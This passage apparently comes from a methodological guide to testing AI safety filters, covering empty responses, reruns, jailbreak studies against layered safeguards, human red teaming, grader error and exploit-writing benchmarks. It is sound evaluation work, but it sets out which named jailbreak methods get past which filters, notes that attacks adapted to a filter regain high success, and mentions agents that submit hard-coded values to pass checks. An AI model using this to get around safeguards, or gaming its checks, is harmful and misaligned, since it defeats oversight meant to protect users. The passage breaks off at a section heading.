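An input filter reads the request before the model responds. If the filter was working and didn't flag the request, the run is a raw miss, whatever the model returned. Dropping such runs would remove known failures of the filter and, in the example, raise its detection rate from 60% to 80%. The exceptions are requests that never reached the filter, perhaps because the provider rejected them for exceeding a rate limit, and requests on which the filter returned no verdict. Missing verdicts can be common when a language model acts as the filter.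 *GMP* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, found that gpt-oss-20b failed to give a valid output on over 90% of items.

Exchange classifiers check both the request and the answer. A blank answer caused by the token limit tests only the request check. The tester can count it as a miss at the request stage and exclude it at the answer stage, but then needs a separate rate for each stage.

The correct detection rate in the example therefore depends on what caused the empty responses. If all 50 were blocks that the software failed to record, the rate is 85%. If an input filter passed all 50 requests and the model then ran out of tokens, the rate is 60%. If none of the 50 requests reached the filter and the failures were random, 80% is a fair estimate.

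Most tests will contain a mixture. Suppose the tester goes back to the raw responses and finds 15 unrecorded blocks, 30 runs in which an input filter passed the request and the model used up its tokens, and 5 requests that failed before reaching the filter. The 15 blocks become catches, the 30 stay as misses and the 5 drop out:

adjusted detection rate = (120 + 15) / (200 − 5) = 69.2%

### Why the remaining runs are not a fair sample

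Dropping empty responses can bias a result as well as make it less precise, because they rarely occur at random. A filter blocks the requests that look most dangerous, and a model is more likely to run out of tokens on long, difficult tasks. In a test of exploit writing, the dangerous tasks and the difficult ones may well be the same.

Saban and colleagues found both patterns, even though their tasks were not attacks. Claude Fable 5.1's filter blocked 71% of the items about code and 3% of those about games. Of the 90 runs that were blank for other reasons, 89 came from one kind of task with very long histories, though that kind made up only about 58% of the benchmark. Dropping the blocked items would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 26% to 45%, but Saban and colleagues warn against comparing such scores across models, because each model would be graded on a different set of items.

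The wording of a request can also affect which runs remain in the results. In *EnigmaForge*, Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles presented in formal notation but accepted some of those written as prose. An average over the puzzles it answered therefore includes none in formal notation.

The size of the error from dropping depends on how many runs are empty and how different they are:

error from dropping = share of empty runs × (detection rate on runs with text − detection rate on empty runs)

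The detection rate on empty runs is the rate the tester would have seen if those runs had been completed. Suppose 50 of 200 requests never reached the filter, and the filter flagged 80% of the other 150. If it would have flagged only 40% of the missing 50, the detection rate on all 200 would be 70%, so the 80% figure is 25% × (80% − 40%), or 10 points, too high. If only 2% of runs were empty, the same difference in detection rates would change the result by less than one point.

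Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. This is the hardest kind of missing data to correct for, because the remaining runs don't show how the missing ones differ. If a model returns an empty response mostly when it would otherwise have written a working exploit, the logged answers will make it look safer than it is, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

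### Empty responses on benign requests

Suppose the tester also sends 200 benign requests, again with invented results. The filter flags 4, and 10 get empty responses. The false-positive rate is 2% if the tester counts the empty responses as unflagged, 2.1% if the tester drops them, and 7% if they were all mistaken blocks. Dropping them barely changes the rate, but it could leave out 10 of the 14 false positives.

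Without evidence about what caused the empty responses, the tester should apply the same rule to the harmful and benign sets. Counting empty responses as blocks gives 85% detection and 7% false positives, while counting them as unflagged gives 60% detection and 2% false positives. A vendor that reports 85% detection and 2% false positives has used the more favourable rule for each set. Using different rules is reasonable only if the logs show different causes, such as blocks on the harmful set and timeouts on the benign one.

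Comparing the two sets also helps identify why responses are empty. In the example, 25% of harmful runs and 5% of benign runs are empty. Network faults should affect both sets about equally if the requests have similar lengths and the tester sends them in mixed order, so the higher rate on the harmful set suggests that the content of the requests matters. The filter may still not be the cause, since harmful requests might also make the model reason for longer and hit its token limit.

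### Reruns

The most direct remedy for an empty response is to rerun the request, which may produce a real outcome. The tester should decide before the test which results call for a rerun and how many attempts to allow. Saban and colleagues retried only when a request failed at the provider, returned no visible answer or reached its output limit without one. They never replaced a usable answer, because rerunning a task until an answer passes would inflate the score.

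Repeating blocked requests distorts a filter test in a similar way. If a filter blocks a given text 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, it blocks all three of three attempts only 51% of the time. Both rates are useful, but the 51% describes an attacker who tries three times. The log should keep every attempt so readers can tell which rate was measured.

Whether to rerun a blocked task depends on the purpose of the test. *PentestEval* (2025), which measures how well models carry out penetration tests, reran the 6 of its 648 exploit-writing runs that ended in refusal and left the refusals out of its capability scores. This makes sense for measuring skill, and it can't have changed the scores much because fewer than 1% of runs were affected. In a test of safeguards, it would discard the refusals the test is meant to measure.

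Rerunning a request with the same settings often fails for the same reason. Saban and colleagues repeated their blank runs with the same limit of 65,536 tokens, and 86 still ended at the limit without an answer. Raising the limit would have been more informative, since it leaves the request unchanged. Other changes alter what the test measures. For five models, 628 of the retries ran with less reasoning than the original requests, and none produced a passing answer. Asking a model to "please continue" adds a turn to the dialogue, which the filter also reads.

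It is also best to change one setting at a time. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* reports eliminating intermittent blank responses by lowering the reasoning effort and raising the token limit together. Its theory that reasoning was using up the token limit is plausible, but the fix doesn't show which change was needed.

In the worked example, the tester could rerun the 30 token-limit runs with a higher limit. The input filter has already passed these requests, so its detection rate should stay at 69.2%. The tester would instead learn how many of the empty responses would have been harmful if the model had had more tokens. If 9 of the 30 reruns end in harmful answers, the true misses rise from 10 to 19, or 9.7% of the 195 requests that reached the filter.

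### Best-case and worst-case bounds

When no log entry or rerun explains a blank, the tester can calculate the rate under the most and least favourable assumptions:

lowest detection rate = flagged runs / all runs

highest detection rate = (flagged runs + unexplained empties) / all runs

The same method gives the 5% to 30% range for true misses and the 2% to 7% range for false positives. These bounds are hard to dispute because they assume nothing about why the responses are empty, but they can be too wide to be useful. Each range is as wide as the share of unexplained empty responses, so a second filter with a detection rate of 75% and no empty responses could be better or worse than the one in the example.

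Finding out why runs were blank narrows the bounds. Once the tester has explained 45 of the 50 blanks, only the 5 failed requests are uncertain, and the range over all 200 requests shrinks to between 67.5% and 70%. Collecting more data doesn't narrow the bounds if the share of blanks stays the same. With 2,000 runs, the range would still be 60% to 85%. The choice of rule matters little when very few runs are blank. *Harm or Humor* assigned blocked and empty outputs to its "harmful" class, but these were under 1% of its samples, so no other rule could have changed its overall accuracy by more than one percentage point.

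Bounds also leave out sampling error. To include it, the tester can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 60% and the upper end of the interval for 85%. With 200 independent requests, that gives a range of about 53% to 89%.

### Reweighting

Reweighting is meant to correct for runs being lost unevenly, by giving more weight to the kinds of request that lost the most. Suppose the 200 requests are 100 long dialogues and 100 single messages, and the 50 empty responses came from requests that failed before reaching the filter.

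| Kind of request | Sent | Empty | With a verdict | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dialogue | 100 | 40 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Single message | 100 | 10 | 90 | 84 | 93.3% |

Dropping the blanks gives 120 out of 150, or 80%, but this overrepresents single messages, which are easier for the filter. The tester sent equal numbers of each kind, so the reweighted rate is the plain average of the two kinds' rates, 60% and 93.3%, which is 76.7%.

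This calculation assumes that the 40 missing dialogues resemble the 60 completed ones. If the missing dialogues were longer or more harmful, 76.7% is still wrong. Reweighting can't help where a whole category is missing, as with Claude Opus 5 and the puzzles in formal notation.

The choice of categories can also decide the result. Saban and colleagues excluded the four models whose filters had blocked items, then compared tasks with long and short histories. When they grouped tasks by the skill tested, the success rate was about 27 points lower for long histories, but the gap disappeared when they grouped tasks by the program that had generated them. A tester who reweights should therefore choose the categories before seeing the results, or report more than one grouping.

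### What to report

A reader can calculate any of these rates from the outcome counts, but can't recover the counts from a percentage. *BioDisclose* gives enough information to recalculate its rates. It reports that 93 of 480 requests to one model were blocked, and gives the disclosure rate both with the blocked requests (21.5%) and without them (26.6%). The following table shows a minimal set of outcome counts for the worked example, after diagnosis but before any reruns.

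| Outcome | Harmful runs | Benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, answer withheld | 100 | 3 |
| Flagged, answer delivered | 20 | 1 |
| Not flagged, model refusal | 12 | 6 |
| Not flagged, harmful answer | 10 | 0 |
| Not flagged, other answer | 8 | 180 |
| Empty, unrecorded block | 15 | 1 |
| Empty, token limit reached | 30 | 7 |
| Empty, request never reached the filter | 5 | 2 |
| Empty, cause unknown | 0 | 0 |
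| **Total** | **200** | **200** |
| Share flagged or blocked, adjusted | 135/195 = 69.2% | 5/198 = 2.5% |
| Range before diagnosis | 60% to 85% | 2% to 7% |

The table should include a row for unknown causes even when the count is zero, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the tester checked for any. Answers that a grader declined to label need their own row, since they also leave a gap in the true-miss rate. Rerun results should go in a separate column with the settings that changed, so that the first attempt remains visible.

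## Red-team dialogues and jailbreaks against filter and model together

A true miss requires the filter and the model to fail on the same request. Running a list of jailbreaks through the filter alone and then through the unprotected model gives a failure rate for each, but not how often both fail on the same jailbreak. Multiplying the two rates gives that figure only if the failures are independent, which they rarely are.

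A safeguard with a higher detection rate can add less protection than one with a lower rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) replayed the same 800 attack prompts against several safeguards around Llama 2, a small open model that refuses readily. One safeguard, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, blocked 514 of the prompts (64%) but added almost no protection, because the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Another, which looks for unusual strings of characters, blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded.

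The tester therefore has to run the filter and the model on the same prompts and link their results for each prompt. This is easy with a fixed list of prompts, because the filter can process them separately and the tester can join the two logs afterwards. An attacker who adjusts prompts to the filter is harder to simulate, because the attack has to run against the complete system.

### Ten jailbreak methods and six filters

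Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, merged five benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests in ten categories. They paired each request with a benign one on the same topic. They applied ten published jailbreak methods from five families: optimisation-based, LLM-assisted, obfuscation-based, tool-based and multi-turn. The targets were five small open models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all from 2023 or 2024. GPT-4 graded the answers.

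The six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard (a small classifier designed to raise fewer false alarms than Prompt Guard), GradSafe (which examines a model's gradients, the signals normally used in training) and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, prompted to act as a detector. All except GradSafe checked answers as well as prompts.

Attack success rates measured without a filter are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against products that have one. TAP, an LLM-assisted attack method, obtained harmful answers from the open model Mistral 7B on 98% of requests without a filter. With a filter at both stages, 55% of the attacks passed InjecGuard, 28% passed OpenAI's service, 8% passed Llama Guard and 1% passed o3.

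These pass rates measure raw misses. For Mistral, Xin and colleagues also compare each filter's verdict on the prompt with whether the attack succeeded, so true misses can be counted.

| Attack | Success with no filter | OpenAI's service: raw misses | OpenAI's service: true misses | Llama Guard: raw misses | Llama Guard: true misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (LLM-assisted) | 94% | 30% | 27% | 13% | 11% |
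| TAP (LLM-assisted) | 98% | 29% | 28% | 13% | 12% |
| ReNeLLM (obfuscation) | 85% | 66% | 53% | 15% | 10% |
| CodeChameleon (tool-based) | 42% | 96% | 40% | 57% | 18% |

Mistral rarely refuses, so almost every PAIR or TAP prompt that got past a filter also produced a harmful response. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3, which declined most of the prompts that Llama Guard missed. The gap between raw misses (prompts that get past the filter) and true misses (those that also produce a harmful response) therefore depends as much on the model as on the filter.

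Llama Guard missed 57% of CodeChameleon's prompts, and the attack succeeded on 42%. Multiplying these rates suggests that 24% of prompts both evaded the filter and worked on the model. The actual figure was 18%, because Llama Guard flagged 57% of the prompts that worked and only 33% of those that didn't.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard flagged 99% of PAIR prompts but let 29% of the attacks through both stages, which is impossible under the paper's definition of passing. For DrAttack, an obfuscation method, one table gives the detection rate of OpenAI's service on Mistral as 70%, while a chart gives it as 32%. The table above includes only attacks for which that table and chart agree within a few percentage points.

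### Caught by at least one filter

The main finding of Xin and colleagues is that nearly every jailbreak method they tested can be detected by at least one filter. However, a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attacks it will face.

The claim is too easy to satisfy if Prompt Guard is included. Prompt Guard flagged every benign request, so its near-perfect detection of attacks is not evidence that it can recognise them. The claim still holds without Prompt Guard, mainly because o3 missed no more than 9% of attacks for any combination of method and model. But o3 also flagged 14% of the benign requests, and it took about seven seconds and cost roughly one cent per item.

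The cheaper filters give much less consistent protection. Llama Guard flagged 96% of plain harmful requests and 6% of benign ones, but it missed 45% of CodeChameleon attacks on the open model Vicuna. GradSafe flagged 97% of plain harmful requests but none of the CodeChameleon prompts on any of the seven models. A test that used only plain requests would not reveal either weakness.

The alternative is to run all six and block a request if any of them flags it. Prompt Guard would then block every benign request. Without it, the other five have false-positive rates of 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 14%, and the combined rate depends on how much their mistakes overlap:

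- if all five make their mistakes on the same requests, the combined rate is 14%
- if their mistakes are independent, it is 1 − (0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.86), or about 36%
- if no two filters flag the same benign request, it is 43%

A chart in the paper gives somewhat different false-positive rates, which would put the range at 12% to 26%. These benign requests cover the same topics as harmful ones (one asks how bomb technology has evolved), so the filters would block ordinary requests less often. The detection rate of "at least one filter" still belongs with the false-positive rate of all the filters together, because pairing it with the rate of the best single filter would describe a system that nobody tested.

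### Attackers who adapt

Most of these attacks were designed to get past a model's training and did not account for filters. Xin and colleagues ran one small test of an attack that did, changing TAP's success criterion so that an answer also had to pass OpenAI's moderation service.

| Test on Mistral 7B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
| Filter present, attack ignores it | 28.4% |
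| Filter present, attack takes it into account | 88.3% |

The filter lowered the attack success rate by 69 points in the first case and 9 points in the second. The adapted attack needed 3.4 rounds on average instead of 2.0. The researchers conclude that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but 1.4 extra rounds of an automated process take little effort. A stronger filter might hold up better, since they tested adaptation against only one filter, which had already missed many ordinary attacks.

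All of Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks used knowledge of the defence. They ran 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench three times each, for 300 attempts per safeguard, with Vicuna 7B as the main target. Seven safeguards surrounded the model. The most important was a guard model, an eight-billion-parameter language model that classifies both requests and answers.

The guard model cut the success rate of the first attack family, a genetic search, from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. In the second family, a language model acted as the attacker, and 19% of its attempts got past the guard model.

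Comparing 3% with 19% understates how much worse the guard did against the second attack. That attack succeeded on only 22% of attempts against the unprotected model, so the guard reduced its success by about three points, which is within sampling error, whereas it prevented nearly all of the harm from the first attack. A larger search budget can't explain the difference, because the second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request and the first tried 720. The researchers attribute it to the guard classifying the first family's prompts as jailbreaks but many of the second family's as benign. The guard may look somewhat weaker than it is, because attacks on a protected model started from prompts that an earlier search had produced without protection.

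The detection rates of other safeguards depended even more on the attack. One filter, which measures how improbable a text is, blocked every prompt with one known suffix but none of the prompts from the genetic search. The probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests on Vicuna but none of those the search had optimised. A single detection rate for such a safeguard therefore mostly reflects the tester's choice of attack.

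### Stacks of safeguards

Several different filters might cover the gaps that one filter leaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by attacking the full stack and comparing the result with the prediction from the separate tests.

The prediction assumes that the stack blocks whatever any member blocks, so an attack should succeed only on requests where every member failed when tested alone. With the guard model removed so that some attacks would get through, the six remaining safeguards had a predicted attack success rate of 47%. The measured rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone, so combining them gave less than half of the predicted improvement.

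The prediction was also too low for benign requests. A benign request counted as falsely refused if it got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. At least one of the seven members refused 60% of these requests when tested alone, so the predicted rate for the stack was 60%. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 benign requests that no member had refused alone. Two of the safeguards cause most of the difficulty in predicting the stack's behaviour. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other sends the model several altered copies of the request. Both change how the model behaves, which affects how the remaining members respond.

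Filters that only approve or block do not interact in this way, so the 14% to 43% range calculated for the five filters above would still apply to them. Any stack that also modifies prompts needs its own test on benign prompts.

The full stack of seven safeguards let through 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference well within sampling error. The false-refusal rate rose from 26% with the guard alone to 83% with the stack. On this evidence, the other six safeguards added no measurable protection against the genetic search and made the system close to unusable. They might have helped against the second attack family, which got past the guard more often, but the researchers did not test the full stack against it.

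A safeguard can also make attacks more successful. Wang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. On ActorAttack, a set of 600 fixed multi-turn prompts, attack success rose from 22.7% without SmoothLLM to 89.3% with it. The cause is not established, but Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a mechanism that could produce such an effect. If small alterations disrupt the model's refusals more than they disrupt the attack, most copies get a compliant answer and the vote selects one of them. A detection rate can't measure this kind of increase because it can't fall below zero.

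### Attacks over many turns

Published results on multi-turn attacks seem to conflict. Xin and colleagues found that the multi-turn method Crescendo succeeded on 43% of requests to GPT-4o without a filter, but only 4% of its attacks passed Llama Guard and 1% passed o3. They conclude that filters can catch gradual escalation because the final harmful answer remains detectable. However, Wang and colleagues found that X-Teaming, another multi-turn method, succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of 13 filter configurations.

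The attacks differ in both their number of turns and whether they adapt to the defence. X-Teaming adapts to whatever defence it meets, while the Crescendo test used an attack that had not been adjusted to the filters. Wang and colleagues' results on Llama 3 allow the two factors to be examined separately. The table shows attack success per dialogue with no filter, with WildGuard (an open moderation model) checking requests, and with GuardReasoner (a filter that reasons before it decides) checking answers.

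| Attack | Turns | Adapts to the defence | No filter | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | One | Yes | 49.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| ActorAttack | Many | No | 22.7% | 15.0% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | Many | Yes | 91.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

Both filters nearly eliminate the successes of LLM-Fuzzer, which adapts, and somewhat reduce those of ActorAttack, which uses many turns. Only X-Teaming, which does both, gets past the filters almost every time. Three attacks are too few to establish that the combination is responsible, and X-Teaming was also by far the strongest attack against the unprotected model. Its slightly higher success rates with filters don't mean that the filters helped it, because the attack ran afresh each time on only 100 requests.

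Three of the 13 configurations judged the answer together with what came before it, yet they still let more than 90% of X-Teaming attacks succeed. Their advantage was on benign requests. Reading the answer as well as the request cut the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that WildGuard flagged from more than 10% to less than 5%. The exception against X-Teaming was GradientCuff, which examines how the model's tendency to refuse changes under small disturbances. It still let 64% of the attacks succeed and had the highest false-positive rate on ordinary instructions.

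### Human red teams

People can change strategy in ways that an automated attack doesn't, so companies also pay testers to attack their systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that testers red-teamed for thousands of hours. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many different harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than a trick that works once, because whoever finds it can share it with people who have no skill at jailbreaking.

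Human red-teaming results are hard to convert into the rates used elsewhere because a benchmark has a fixed number of requests, whereas human testers choose what to try, learn from failures and stop when they lose interest. Testing hours can serve as a rough denominator. By the rule of three, no success in 1,000 hours would be compatible with a rate as high as one success every 333 hours. But the rule assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, and an expert who has studied the filter for a month is more likely to succeed in an hour than a beginner. The result is therefore better understood as showing whether a certain number of people, with certain incentives and a certain amount of information about the system, found a way through.

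*Constitutional Classifiers* also measured refusals in ordinary use. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Treating those 19 as a simple proportion gives a Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%. The increase was smaller than for any baseline in the comparison. In a service with a million conversations a day, an increase of this size would mean about 3,800 more refusals daily.

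People spent thousands of hours attacking one version of the filters, but the figure of 0.38% more refused conversations comes from a later version. The researchers trained the later version with improved methods to block dangerous chemistry questions, under a different constitution (the written rules that define what the filter should block). The evidence that this version resists jailbreaks comes from automated tests on attacks held back from its training. The human testing and the refusal rate therefore do not give a single operating point.

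The same difficulty can arise with the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic organised human red teaming with support from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for outsiders to find security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked the system. Outside testers have less reason than the developer to stop early, which makes the evidence stronger. But they tested various versions, and fixing the weaknesses found in one version normally makes the filter stronger and may change its false-positive rate. Each successful attack, block of testing hours and refusal rate should therefore be reported with the filter's version number.

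### When the grader is wrong

Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase. This rule is crude because an answer without such a phrase can still be useless.

Souly and colleagues published the grader StrongREJECT in 2024 to address the problem that a jailbreak can appear to succeed even when the answer is worthless to an attacker. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes how StrongREJECT scores every refusal zero, then rates the remaining answers for how specific and convincing they are.

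Mu compared six graders with human labels on two datasets. The harder dataset contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. None is an explicit refusal, and people had judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores each part, matched the human labels on 95.2% of the answers. StrongREJECT matched them on 93.0%, and the JailbreakBench grader, which prompts a language model for one overall verdict, matched them on 85.5%.

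The 85.5% agreement obscures the JailbreakBench grader's errors because most of the answers were harmless and easy to agree on. The published rates imply that the grader found about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly marked about 30 of the 257 failures as successes. It would therefore report about 85 successful attacks instead of 73. The total is less wrong than the individual labels because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

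They cancel much less when a filter works well. The expected result is:

measured harmful share = true share × grader's recall + (1 − true share) × grader's false-positive rate

Suppose 100 substantive answers get past a filter and 5 are truly harmful. With the error rates from this dataset, the JailbreakBench grader would report about 15 and JADES about 8. If a better filter left only 1 harmful answer in 100, the two graders would report about 12 and 5. A fivefold improvement would look like a small one, because most of the reported harm now comes from the grader's mistakes. A tester who has labelled a sample by hand can correct for this:

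true share = (measured share − grader's false-positive rate) / (grader's recall − grader's false-positive rate)

The correction is reliable only to the extent that the grader makes the same errors on the new answers, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Mu worked alone and used two English datasets of a few hundred answers each. Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the graders. JADES was one of those graders, although it also came first on the dataset its developers had not made. Five of the six graders ran on the same underlying language model, which makes the comparison fairer but means the results may differ with the models the graders' developers recommend.

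Graders can also miss harmful answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed used StrongREJECT's rubric, and one of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful, while the grader labelled 402 harmful. Most of these answers were selected because they were difficult, so the gap would be smaller in a random sample. Replacing the grader's labels with the human ones raised attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. When asked the same question twice, the grader changed its harmful-or-not verdict 4.7% of the time. Errors of this size can't explain the fall from 74% to 3% that the guard model achieved, but they could easily change the ranking of safeguards that differ by a few points.

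The last problem is that a grader may give no verdict. In the same study, the grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, or 3%. Of these, 197 came from the genetic search, the attack that succeeded most often. Under that attack, 28 of the unprotected model's 300 answers had no verdict. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and found 167 of them harmful.

Counting the missing verdicts as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard. For the unprotected model, it would have lowered the rate from 74% to 66%. Counting all the missing verdicts as harmful would have raised that rate to 75%, and dropping them would have changed it only slightly, to about 73%.

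The guard model had no missing verdicts under the genetic search, because it blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. Counting missing verdicts as safe would therefore have improved only the unprotected model's score, reducing the guard's measured benefit from 71 points to 63.

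## Exploit-writing tasks

A tester can check whether an exploit works by running it against the flawed software in an isolated environment. This removes much of the disagreement between graders about what counts as a success, but failures are harder to interpret. A run that produces no working exploit is evidence about the filter only if the filter blocked the request. The model may instead have declined or lacked the skill, or the test may have been broken.

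### Checking an exploit by running it

Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure how well AI agents write exploits for flaws that developers have already fixed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks: 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 on the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit. Each target holds a secret value that the agent can read only by running code without permission, so submitting the right value proves that it did.

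*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in V8, but grades the attempts more finely. It divides the work into 16 steps in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each step by executing what the agent submits. The agent sees the patch that repaired the flaw and has up to 300 turns. V8's normal defences stay on, whereas the main *ExploitGym* runs switch off standard defences.

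Even with a check this direct, the tester has to decide what counts as success, because an agent in *ExploitGym* can obtain the secret through a different flaw from the one in the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 secrets but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of both benchmarks, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public. That model captured 226 secrets, 157 of them through the intended flaw.

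Wang, Schiller and colleagues use the lower count as their main score because it means every agent faces the same problem. AI judges read each successful run to decide which flaw the agent used. On 58 runs that people had also labelled, one judge agreed with the human label on all 58 and the other on 56. The higher count is more relevant for a filter test, since an attacker who gets in has succeeded whichever flaw they used. GPT-5.5's success rate is 13.4% by the lower count and 23.4% by the higher count.

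Exploit code can run without achieving its intended effect. In *PentestEval*, a benchmark of penetration-testing skills, nine older models wrote exploits that ran without syntax errors 69% of the time on average, but achieved the intended effect only 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7, the figures were 61% and 11%. A grader that checked only whether the code ran would have counted more than twice as many successes as there were.

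Agents can also try to pass a check without doing the work. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed value where the exploit was supposed to discover one. None earned credit for it, because the test changes those values between rounds.

### Why an attempt fails

The main *ExploitGym* runs took place under programmes that let approved security researchers use models without the providers' filters. The models could still refuse because of their training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 times and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, declined 23 times. The benchmark counts these runs as failures. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 898 tasks, or 6.0%. If each of its refusals was on a different task, excluding those tasks would raise the rate to 6.3%, and if it could have solved all 36, the rate would be 10.0%.

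Other runs failed because the agent gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 15 tasks and 67 minutes for the older Opus 4.6. It often stopped after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. That conclusion may be right, it may be a technical mistake, or it could conceivably be a refusal that doesn't look like one. If another model solved the same task, the tester at least knows that the conclusion was wrong.

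Time limits also affect results. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks, and Mythos Preview solved more tasks with six hours than with two. Some tasks may also be impossible. Wang, Schiller and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every flaw, and all their models and runs together solved 239 tasks. Nobody knows how many of the other 659 can be solved. Tasks that someone has already solved are better for testing a filter, because blocking an attempt at an impossible task does not prevent an exploit.

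*ExploitBench* checks for refusals separately from its scoring, using a program that searches the transcripts for textbook refusals after the runs. The paper does not report how many it found. A run that ends in a refusal keeps credit for the steps it had completed, so one can't tell from the score alone whether the model reached its limit or declined to continue.

Provider errors can also be mistaken for a lack of skill. Lee and Brumley repeated their runs with coaching messages that urged the agent to keep going. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the faulty code for 40 of the 41 flaws without coaching and 29 with it, while API failures that ended runs early became about three times as common. Reaching the code mostly requires reading the patch, so the decline is probably due more to interrupted runs than to any loss of ability.

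The role of the providers' filters is also unclear. Lee and Brumley used the general APIs for the eight public models and state that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, however, state that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the results to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. A developer may be able to run its models without the filters that customers encounter, so these scores are better evidence of capability than of how well the safeguards work.

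A filter test therefore needs an outcome scale that separates these cases. The first row below is for runs that cannot be placed on the scale.

| Outcome | How the tester recognises it | Did the user receive harmful content? |
|---|---|---|
| Test failure | A provider error, or a known working exploit also fails | Unknown |
| Blocked at the start | A block signal on the first call | No |
| Model refusal | The model declines in words | No |
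| Failed attempt | The code doesn't run or has no effect | No |
| Flaw triggered | The flawed version crashes and the repaired one doesn't | Depends on the threshold |
| Partial control | The code passes some checks beyond a crash | Depends on the threshold |
| Working exploit | The code does what the attacker had no permission to do | Yes |

An agent can make progress before a block or refusal stops it, so the tester should record both the highest outcome the agent reached and the reason it stopped.

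### The same model with and without the filter

A low exploit rate behind a filter doesn't show that the filter works, because the model may be unable to write the exploits anyway. To measure the filter's effect, the tester runs the same model on the same tasks twice, once with the filter and once without:

exploits prevented = share of tasks solved without the filter − share solved with it

Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without OpenAI's default filters. It solved 120 tasks without them, but no exploit attempt succeeded once they were switched on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 valid requests to the model and did not get beyond exploring its environment.

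The 88.2% measures how often the filters stopped the agent at the start, not how much harm they prevented. GPT-5.5 had failed on 778 of the 898 tasks without any filter, so the filters lowered its success rate by 13.4 percentage points, or 23.4 points if exploits of other flaws count. If the same filters blocked GPT-5.4 equally often, they could have prevented at most 54 exploits of the intended flaws, the number it achieved without them.

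Zero successes is a strong result against this kind of request. If the filtered runs included all 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate for those tasks at 2.5%. But the comparison used default prompts, which didn't disguise their purpose. Xin and colleagues found that a filter that sharply reduced a jailbreak's success had little effect once the attack was adapted to it, and exploit requests may well be adaptable in the same way.

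An agent's results vary between runs, which can make a filter look effective when it isn't. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times per flaw. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 flaws, but on a typical one it did so in two of the three runs. Suppose a tester runs every task once without a filter, then repeats only the solved tasks with the filter on, and each of these has a two-thirds chance of success. About a third will fail the second time even if the filter does nothing.

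Wang, Schiller and colleagues used this kind of selection in a separate test of standard software defences, repeating only the tasks that agents had solved. GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21. Chance may account for some of this decline but can't plausibly explain most of it. Repeating all tasks, including the failures, avoids the problem because new successes can then offset chance losses. Running each task several times also shows how much the results vary when the filter stays the same.

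Runs with and without the filter should be the same in every other respect, including the software that runs the agent. In *ExploitBench*, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the browser engine on 13 flaws with a neutral program and on 20 with OpenAI's own Codex software. A tester who used one program with the filter and the other without it could mistake this difference for an effect of the filter. Time limits can also distort the comparison, because a filter that slows each call leaves the agent with fewer attempts. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead because providers differ in speed, and this also keeps a filter's delay from being counted as protection.

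### Partial progress and true misses

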